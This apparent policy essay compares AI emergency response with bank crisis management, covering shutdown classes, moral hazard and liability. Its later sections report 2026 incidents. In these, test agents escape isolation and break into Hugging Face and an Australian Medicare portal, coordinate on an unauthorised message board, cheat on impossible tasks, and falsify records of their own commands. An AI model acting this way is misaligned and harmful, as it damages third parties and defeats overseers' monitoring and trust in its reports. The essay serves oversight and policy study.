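|---|---|---|
| 0 | One system or, at most, one data centre | Limited, although the incident may still do serious damage |
| 1 | Many data centres, parts of the communications network, or autonomous robots | Severe economic damage and possible failure of supply chains |
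| 2 | Power and industrial production over wide areas | Almost certainly catastrophic, with food, water and medical care at risk |

A developer can often handle Class 0 alone. Class 1 requires governments, and probably several of them, because an AI system running in many places will not stay within one country. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose control of their future altogether, and he wants the highest political authorities to decide. Each step up would need approval at a higher level, an idea he takes from nuclear escalation plans.

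The response begins with **containment**, in which responders cut off what the system needs to operate, such as computing power, network connections or electricity. The system may survive in a restricted form. During **neutralisation**, responders make sure that it cannot resume when they restore those services. If they cannot find every copy, the surest method is to leave restrictions in place or replace the affected equipment, but either could take so long that the response does more harm than the incident. **Recovery** restores essential services and government. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by its speed and by whether people can still change course later. A government that restored the power supply but kept its emergency powers permanently would fail the second test.

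He suggests using a class of measures when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly the damage those measures would do. Taken literally, this is too late. Damage that has already happened cannot justify a shutdown, which can only prevent damage still to come. The decision also depends on whether the alarm is real and whether the shutdown would work. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, s the chance that a shutdown would then succeed, H the harm it would prevent and C the harm it would do, a shutdown does more good than harm on average when

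p · s · H > C

Suppose H is 100, C is 20 and the shutdown is certain to work. Officials should act if they think the alarm is more than 20 percent likely to be real. If the shutdown works only half the time, that threshold rises to 40 percent. If reserves of food, medicine and backup power reduce C to 5, the two thresholds fall to 5 and 10 percent. Reserves therefore give officials more practical freedom to respond without any change in the law. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with any confidence for a disaster on the scale of Class 2.

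Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence before a Class 2 shutdown, the most destructive option, but he admits that officials may not be able to get it quickly enough. His plan leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, and it does not work out how countries would coordinate. He also says little about how to tell an accident from a hostile system, although the right response depends on the difference. Because of these gaps, Classes 1 and 2 can help organise research, but a government could not carry them out today. Class 0 is much closer to practice, since a developer can isolate a system or close a data centre with the tools it already has.

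### Does AI have a lender of last resort?

When bank buffers fail, a central bank can stop a run by supplying the whole system with the cash depositors fear they will not get, and it can create as much as it needs. Mehta claims that no equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has begun to spread, which makes the safeguards put in place beforehand more important. Mehta is right about the instrument, because the harm from a spreading AI system does not come from a shortage that someone could fill.

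Responders to an AI failure mostly have to cut off access, computing power or network connections. This is politically harder than lending to a troubled bank, which usually needs the loan even if it is reluctant to ask, because customers of a withdrawn model lose a service they are paying for. A promise of financial support can also restore confidence before any money is spent, as the Federal Reserve's promise to buy corporate bonds did in 2020. A threat to cut off computing power could deter a careless company, but it would not correct a fault in a model's training.

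The large cloud companies are in the position most like a central bank's. Most developers and many of their customers depend on a few of these companies for computing power, and the companies can deny it to a dangerous model within minutes if they know where it is running. But a central bank has a public duty to protect the financial system and gets its emergency powers from law, while a cloud company has a contract with the customer it would cut off, and may own a share of that customer or compete with it.

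The comparison with a lender works better for customers who have lost a withdrawn model. Hospitals or power companies in that position lack something others could provide. A government could arrange in advance for another developer's model, or spare computing power, to keep essential services running. This would help them roughly as an emergency loan helps a sound bank, and it would make the withdrawal easier to order. But nobody can build a data centre during an emergency, so the supply would be limited in a way that money is not, and the replacement model might share the flaw that caused the withdrawal.

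Geithner's experience suggests that any single instrument may not be enough. Lending did not end the panic of 2008, and the government also had to guarantee debts, add capital and wind down failing firms. Large banks must now keep "living wills", plans for closing them without bringing down other firms, and Mehta proposes similar plans for interrupting or retiring dangerous AI models. To write one, a developer would have to find out which products and customers depend on the model, including some it might not expect. Regulators can take over a failing bank and carry out its plan even if its managers object, but in most places a plan for retiring an AI model would still depend on the developer's consent.

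## Whether readiness to respond weakens prevention

Giving governments more power to deal with bank failures may make failures more likely, because banks and their creditors take less care when they expect a rescue. If this moral hazard is large enough, better responses to failures could cancel out the gains from prevention.

A hypothetical bank has £100 to invest, £8 from shareholders and £92 from creditors. It can earn £4 for certain, or make a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing £20. On average the bet earns nothing. But if the bank loses, its shareholders lose only their £8, and the creditors lose the other £12. The shareholders therefore gain £6 on average from the bet, which gives them an incentive to prefer it to the certain £4.

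Creditors who see the danger will ask for an extra £12 if the bet succeeds, to make up for the £12 they lose if it fails. The shareholders then either gain or lose £8, so they break even on average and prefer the safe £4. A government guarantee removes the creditors' reason to ask for the extra £12, so the bank makes the bet and the public loses £6 on average.

### Evidence from German banks

Governments mostly rescue banks that are already in trouble, so comparing banks that expect rescues with banks that don't can't show whether expecting a rescue makes a bank riskier. In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) addressed this problem using data on capital support and bank failures in Germany from 1995 to 2006. Regional politics there affected a troubled bank's chance of getting help but, they assumed, not how risky the bank was. When a bank's expectation of a bailout rose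 by two standard deviations, a large change, its probability of serious distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. The estimate depends on the assumption about politics, which would be wrong if, for example, local politicians also pushed banks to make bad loans.

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) studies the effects of a 2001 decision, which followed a legal challenge, to remove German savings banks' long-standing government guarantees. After the decision, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while German banks that had never had the guarantees made no similar change. Investors also began to demand more interest on the savings banks' bonds.

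Both studies support the objection, and the second does so without the assumption about politics. But the savings banks' guarantee was permanent and free, so the German evidence applies more to guarantees of that kind than to emergency powers that a government uses rarely and charges for.

### Can a government limit the incentive?

Geithner wanted regulators to offset moral hazard mainly before a crisis. In the example, a rule requiring £20 of capital would make the shareholders bear the whole loss, so they would choose the safe investment. He also wanted to leave investors unsure how quickly help would come and how extensive it would be, so that they would stay careful.

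His third remedy was to make emergency loans at an interest rate well above normal but below the market rate in a panic. Firms outside the regulated system would face tougher conditions, which would give them a reason to accept regulation.

Regulation is the best supported of these remedies, but it depends on supervisors noticing the risk in time, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not do so.

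A charge changes behaviour only if it depends on risk. If the government charged the invented bank a flat £6, the bank would pay it whatever it did, so it would still make the bet. A £6 charge on the bet alone would reduce the shareholders' average gain to zero, so they would take the safe £4. Interest on an emergency loan falls between the two, because only banks that need help pay it, but they pay after they have taken the risk, and a banker who expects to have left by then may ignore it.

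Leaving creditors unsure whether they will be rescued is the weakest remedy. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had no insurance and no promise of rescue, yet they left their money there until the run began. The fear of loss that is supposed to make creditors careful also makes them run. Geithner himself traced panics to uncertainty about who would bear the losses, so a government that uses this remedy needs to end the uncertainty at the right moment.

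### When refusing help leads to a larger rescue

A government can also try to reduce moral hazard by refusing to help. Geithner thought this could backfire in a panic. He believed that creditors' losses at Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual in 2008 had forced the government to offer wider guarantees and a larger stimulus. Investors would remember the larger rescue, so the attempt to discourage risk-taking might have led them to expect help in the next crisis.

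He had a similar objection to laws that forbid rescues. If investors believe the law will hold, a panic can destroy the financial system. If they expect politicians to allow a rescue anyway, they take the same risks as before, and help arrives late.

Whether refusing a rescue costs more than granting one depends on how likely the failure is to spread. Suppose a rescue costs 10 and a wider panic would cost 100. Counting only those costs, refusal is cheaper if the chance of a panic is below 10 percent. If refusal also makes other firms more careful, and their caution is worth 15, the limit rises to 25 percent. Geithner's argument is therefore strong when many firms look weak, but much less so when one firm has failed through fraud. The events of 2008 fit it, but nobody can know how large the rescue would have been if the government had saved Lehman.

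Rescuing the system also doesn't require saving every firm. Geithner pointed out that a much smaller share of financial institutions survived the crisis as independent companies in the United States than in other major economies. Shareholders and managers who expect to lose their firm even in a rescue still have a reason to be careful, although the firm's creditors may not.

The evidence justifies making firms pay for the risks they take before a crisis, since neither vague promises nor refusals to help during a crisis seem to be reliable substitutes. It doesn't justify leaving governments without emergency powers.

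### Who should authorise a rescue?

Rescues also raise a question of democratic accountability, because officials decide which firms survive and who bears the losses, often with public money. Geithner found this objection more convincing than moral hazard. He agreed that elected legislators should have a say in these decisions, but thought they should have it before the crisis.

His reason was a cycle he had seen in Washington. Officials react slowly at first, and the crisis outgrows their powers. The legislature grants new ones, and officials use them to help banks, which infuriates the public. The economy usually keeps getting worse for a while after the banks have stabilised, so people see bankers recovering while they lose their own jobs. Politicians then take the powers away and promise never to grant them again, so the next officials have to start over. Officials who don't use their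 emergency powers are blamed for the damage.

Geithner observed that the safest course for each legislator is to vote against a rescue until their vote is needed to pass it. Central banks can act without a vote, so governments rely on them too much and may treat an insolvent bank as if it were only short of cash.

He proposed that legislatures use calm times to set the goals and limits of emergency powers. They could require a supermajority on the committee that uses a power, or separate approval from the central bank and the finance ministry. They could also make officials publish the terms of each rescue and submit to a review afterwards. The systemic risk exception that US authorities used in 2023 already works roughly this way. He regretted that finance had no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, to carry out the reviews.

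A later review can punish a bad decision and improve the next one, but it may not be able to reverse the original decision. That matters less when an official lends money against good collateral than when the official closes a company or seizes its property. Legislators who authorise powers in advance also have to trust people they have not yet chosen.

Mehta discusses that danger in his plan for a government office that would collect warnings about AI models. The office could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, press companies to work with intelligence services, order them to build backdoors into their systems, or punish those that fall out of political favour. Making the scheme voluntary at first offers limited protection, because a later government could take over the system and make reporting compulsory.

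Mehta would limit by law what the office may do with the data and would keep model weights and users' data out of the reports. A board with members from AI companies and civil society would oversee the office, and courts could review its most important decisions. The office's powers would expire unless the legislature renewed them. He thinks these safeguards would reduce the danger but not remove it.

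The last safeguard, an expiry date, conflicts with Geithner's advice. Expiry dates ended both the Treasury's power to put new capital into banks and the guarantees that Congress restored in 2020. An expiry date protects the public if officials abuse a power, but it can also remove the power shortly before they need it. A legislature could reduce the conflict by scheduling the renewal vote well before the expiry date and extending the power briefly if an emergency is under way. Court review involves a similar trade-off, because requiring a judge to approve a shutdown beforehand can prevent abuse but may delay a response that has to happen within hours.

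### Making AI developers pay for harm

A bank rescue keeps the bank running, whereas most responses to an AI failure take a model away from its developer. A developer that expects a quick shutdown has more to lose from a failure, so in this respect readiness to respond should strengthen prevention. Moral hazard can still arise where the response spares someone a loss. A hospital may not pay for its own fallback if the government has promised a replacement model, and a developer may take more risk if it expects public agencies to clean up.

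The larger problem is that developers can leave others to bear the losses they cause, even if no one has promised a rescue. Liability law is meant to correct this by making developers pay for those losses. In the earlier example of a $10 billion failure, a developer that bore only $1 billion of the loss had no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard worth $100 million a year to society. With full liability, it would buy the safeguard. But if it can pay victims only $3 billion before it goes bankrupt, its total loss is $4 billion, including the $1 billion it already bore. The safeguard is then worth only $40 million a year to the developer, less than the $50 million it costs.

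Nuclear power has the same problem on a larger scale. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that this lets victims get compensation quickly but does not reduce the damage an accident could do. Someone other than the operator bears any loss above the limit. The paper still suggests that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards, with a federal body certifying those that comply. That could work if certification were demanding enough to make up for developers' weaker incentive to prevent losses above the cap.

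American courts can already hold a company to a higher standard than its industry's usual practice. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk without one. Kierans and colleagues conclude that even voluntary AI safety standards may carry legal weight, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable. By the reasoning in the tugboat case, a developer that had never rehearsed shutting down a dangerous model might have trouble defending itself, since a rehearsal costs little.

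Proving who caused the harm may be harder. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. A court would have to decide whether either company had contributed to the loss and whether it should have prevented the misuse. Nuclear operators can be liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues take this as a precedent for AI. The precedent supports holding developers responsible for misuse, though less strongly if they were careful.

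Insurance can compensate victims and also encourage prevention, because insurers can charge less to developers with better safeguards. Courts, insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they meet the minimum rules, according to research that Kierans and colleagues cite. But a flat premium would recreate the moral hazard of a free guarantee. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to base a fair price on, and a large enough disaster could cost more than they can pay.

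The EU abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, but they usually struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect.

### Writing the rules before an AI crisis

Governments could try to avoid Geithner's cycle in AI by preparing rules before the first catastrophe. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British policy institute Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could briefly change this. They want governments to draft agreements in advance, in parts that officials can combine to suit the event. American officials drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before countries were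 willing to adopt one in 2016, and the draft sped up agreement.

At home, governments would have emergency powers that took effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Officials could quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. A preset trigger would let officials act without waiting for a slow legislature and make it harder for them to use the powers on a pretext. But the trigger would have to describe a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen, and if it were too narrow, officials would lack the powers when they needed them.

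Wilkinson and colleagues base their advice on three past crises. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments could work through the existing central banks, finance ministries and G20, and the harm had hit all the major economies at once. The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 machines in about 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority or a plan. Covid-19 did far more damage, yet distrust and national rivalry prevented a coordinated response.

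Three cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, and the 2008 example is less encouraging than it looks. Wilkinson and colleagues count the Dodd-Frank Act among the reforms that strengthened financial oversight, but it also cut back emergency powers that had helped to end the panic. Rules can be written quickly after a crisis, but they may be shaped more by anger at how it was handled than by what responders will need in future.

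Curi reported for Axios on October 9, 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They considered the most likely event to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises covered many scenarios and that it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

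Not everyone in the security industry shares this expectation. Anthropic's chief executive warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, and Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calling that warning "far-fetched". The forecast is also hard to assess because the insiders are anonymous and Curi does not give their reasoning.

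According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies think regulation has no chance of passing now but want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Their planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly. They expect this to be difficult because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download open-weight models. Some Democrats have proposed a pause in advanced AI development or a ban on superintelligence. A required "kill switch" has support in both parties, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

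Companies know things about their models that legislators need to learn, so this contact could improve the eventual law. It could also leave Congress with drafts that protect the companies, at a moment when nobody has time to read them closely. Mehta suggests guarding against industry influence by disclosing private meetings, making officials wait before taking jobs at AI companies, and giving regulators enough technical staff to check what the companies tell them. Congress could adopt all three before a crisis and publish draft emergency laws early enough for critics to object.

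## The AI incidents of 2026 along the three dimensions

By the end of 2026, people drafting emergency laws for AI had some real failures to learn from. In the best-known cases, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) entered computer systems they had no permission to use, though nobody had told them to. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they show what made the failures possible, what limited the harm, and who was free to act.

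### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model it never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

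The isolation failed, and agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

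The test contributed to the incident because some of its tasks had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags, but expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never included a check on how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

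OpenAI had also removed safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the tested models' full abilities. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This second result probably overstates how well the monitoring would detect future incidents, since OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one.

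### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these chances, and OpenAI's report gives their dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board |
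| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it |
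| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alert reached OpenAI | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | |

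The longest delay came after detection. A team had seen the problem more than six weeks before the breach. On June 27, the monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly identified the test behind it but misjudged how serious it was. On July 5, OpenAI took strong action to address the service the agents had compromised, but not the agents' behaviour. Within three days of the repair, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

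OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27, before this rule, someone would have had to make the case for stopping the test. The company is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert, and is setting out more clearly who may stop a run or approve resuming it. These are OpenAI's own descriptions of its plans, and METR's investigation did not cover them.

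### What limited the damage

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses AI to find suspicious patterns in security records. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with the company's public models and data.

Hugging Face's defences may not be the only reason the damage was limited. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and METR does not know why. It also helped that the agents were looking for information about a test. An attacker with similar access who wanted to harm the company could have done much more damage.

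Safety filters on other companies' models hindered the response. Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker using it. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and staff used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. Developers cannot recall open weights after a failure, which also meant that no provider could block Hugging Face from using the model. Commercial providers could offer a similar advantage by approving security teams for less restricted access before an emergency.

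Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in and could defend its own systems, but it could not shut down the agents or identify their operator. OpenAI, which was running the agents, could have stopped them at any time but did not connect them with the attack until July 20. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The warning-sharing body that Gekker and colleagues propose might have helped OpenAI make the connection sooner.

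### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19 Australian time (June 18 in the United States), another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, the agent got past restrictions on the Medicare portal, read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server.

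The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible later asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The portal's design limited the damage even though nobody noticed the intrusion for almost two months. The portal was separate from the main Medicare system and held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". This kind of containment is valuable because it works without anyone having to detect the intrusion or respond to it.

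OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing what it described as billions of agent runs. It notified the Australian government on September 10, 83 days after the access (84 counting from the American date, June 18). About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, and another 29 before it emailed the government. OpenAI may have needed some of those 29 days to establish what the agent had done, but a preliminary warning would have let the government check the server in the meantime.

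The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI emailed it to an address for public reports of security flaws, where staff first read it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before that email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report. It is not known whether Altman was aware of the breach when they met.

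The government announced the breach on September 24. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

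The delay did little harm because the agent apparently did not return and the damage was not growing. If the agent had kept its access, or if criminals had found the same flaw, 83 days would have been more than enough time to exploit it. Until September 10, only OpenAI knew enough to act. Once the agency responsible for Medicare read the email, it could investigate and repair its own server, but it had no control over the agent.

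### What Australia has done since

On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by several of its agencies. HeadTopics reports that the government plans mandatory safety standards and a new regulator that could test models independently and impose large penalties. Companies that report incidents promptly would probably receive some protection from those penalties.

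The recommendation on reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is less definite than some of the headlines. The government is also studying a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, and it plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law.

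In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*. Such a duty could have eliminated much of the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet found the break-in. The government has withheld the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has understood why its own monitoring failed.

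### Tests that reached real companies

Developers also hire outside companies to test their models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. One of these companies, Irregular, has run evaluations for several developers. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that one incident involving Irregular and another involving Britain's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

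Other developers had similar failures in tests, although it is unclear which of these tests Irregular ran. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Malicious software published by one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* briefly reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in a cybersecurity test in May. Anthropic's first affected test was in April, although the article calls the Gemini case the first known of its kind.

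There is no clear public record of when the contractor, the developers and the affected companies each learned of these events, but Anthropic's disclosure came at least three months after the first of its tests to go wrong. A delay that long matters more when developers share a contractor, because one mistake in its setup could cause correlated failures in tests of several companies' models. If the contractor told only the client whose test had failed, the others could keep running tests with the same mistake.

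Using an outside contractor to run a test also spreads responsibility over more organisations. The developer owns the model, the contractor may control the computers running the test, and the company whose systems the model enters may have no relationship with either. Contracts between the developer and the contractor could specify who must stop the test and who must warn the affected company. They could also require the contractor to tell its other clients about a faulty test setup without identifying the developer whose model exposed it.

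### What the developers paused

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began by stopping the model most responsible for it. By July 23, staff believed they had shut down every job using that family of models, but on July 29 they found another copy running. Even with full control of its own computers, OpenAI needed more than a week to find every version of the model.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, for its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its August 26 summary, OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold and some research was resuming under new controls. It now required monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model used tools during reinforcement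 learning or tests. The company restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

Anthropic announced on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

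OpenAI soon paused again. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

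This record contradicts the simplest prediction about competition, that no developer will stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI said the first pause involved significant cost and delay, and shelving a nearly finished model must also have been expensive. However, both training pauses came only after incidents, and the September incident happened just 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. Either the new safeguards were still inadequate, or better monitoring caught a kind of behaviour that OpenAI would previously have missed, or both. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on a test result before releasing the model.

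In each case the developer chose when to stop and when to continue. Outsiders could not verify that the safeguards were good enough to restart training, and no emergency law forced the developer to show them. The decisions therefore provide little evidence about what a leading developer would do if a competitor were close behind and no embarrassing incident had become public.

### Were these human failures?

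Some security specialists see little in these events that is specific to AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons of the Hugging Face breach are old ones: isolate the computers that run untrusted code, limit what each account may do, and watch for stolen credentials. It considers the attacker's speed and independence new, but not its methods.

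Better human decisions at several points would probably have prevented or shortened an incident. People gave the agents impossible tasks, removed safeguards, left the monitoring off and let the test continue after the June 27 alert. In Australia, the government kept an outdated website online, and OpenAI waited 29 days before emailing a public inbox. Anthropic's models reached real organisations because someone had set up the tests incorrectly.

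People's mistakes explain only part of what the agents did. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing for hidden files and testing the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do similar things during the cyber tests. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during training. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but continued. Others found the message board and refused to join in, so the conditions of the test did not fully determine what each agent did.

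The two explanations call for different remedies. Configuring a test correctly protects against the escape routes its designers have thought of, while a model that stops when a task is impossible is safer even if they have missed one. OpenAI is working on both. Its comparison with the ChatGPT setup suggests that deployment conditions matter a great deal, but with this many agents, even a large reduction may not be enough. If 700 agents would have joined an attack and a safeguard made each one a hundred times less likely to do so, the expected number joining would still be about seven. The actual number could be lower because agents influence one another, but even one agent can do a great deal of damage.

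Calling an incident a human failure also doesn't make a repeat unlikely, because people will again misconfigure tests and misjudge some alerts. Like nuclear engineers before it, OpenAI now says its safeguards must be independent of one another, since agents can search for gaps faster and more thoroughly than people.

### Incidents nobody knows about

Researchers can study only the incidents that someone detects and discloses, and these may not be typical. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruder, OpenAI might not have searched its old records, and the Australian government might still not know about the access to its portal.

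Besides the Medicare breach, another case emerged in September, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, which EU rules may have required, but would not say when the report arrived. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

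Counts of disclosed incidents can make a careful developer look worse than a careless one. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. The first detects 50 and discloses them all, while the second detects 10 and discloses five. An outsider who compared only the disclosed totals would think the first company ten times as dangerous, although both failed equally often and the first is more likely to learn from its failures. A rising count may likewise reflect more failures or just better monitoring.

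The hidden cases could be milder or worse than the known ones. A developer is more likely to notice an intrusion that causes an outage or prompts a complaint, which would make the known cases more severe than average. But an agent that hides its actions well could do more damage than one that leaves obvious traces. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had made a different command appear in place of the one they had run. All the falsifications it saw were small, but they show that investigators cannot always treat an agent's own record as a complete account.

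The public evidence about the Hugging Face attack is also limited. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between July 7 and 13. They did not cover the earlier warning signs or OpenAI's response, so information about those comes mainly from OpenAI. They had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

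METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. It had already documented dozens of further cases across the major AI companies. Systematic logs would give a better picture than a list of incidents reported in the news, especially if companies also recorded how many tests they ran and how closely they monitored them. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a failure rate. Investigators would also need to be able to get access without a company's invitation, as the agency that investigates American plane crashes can.

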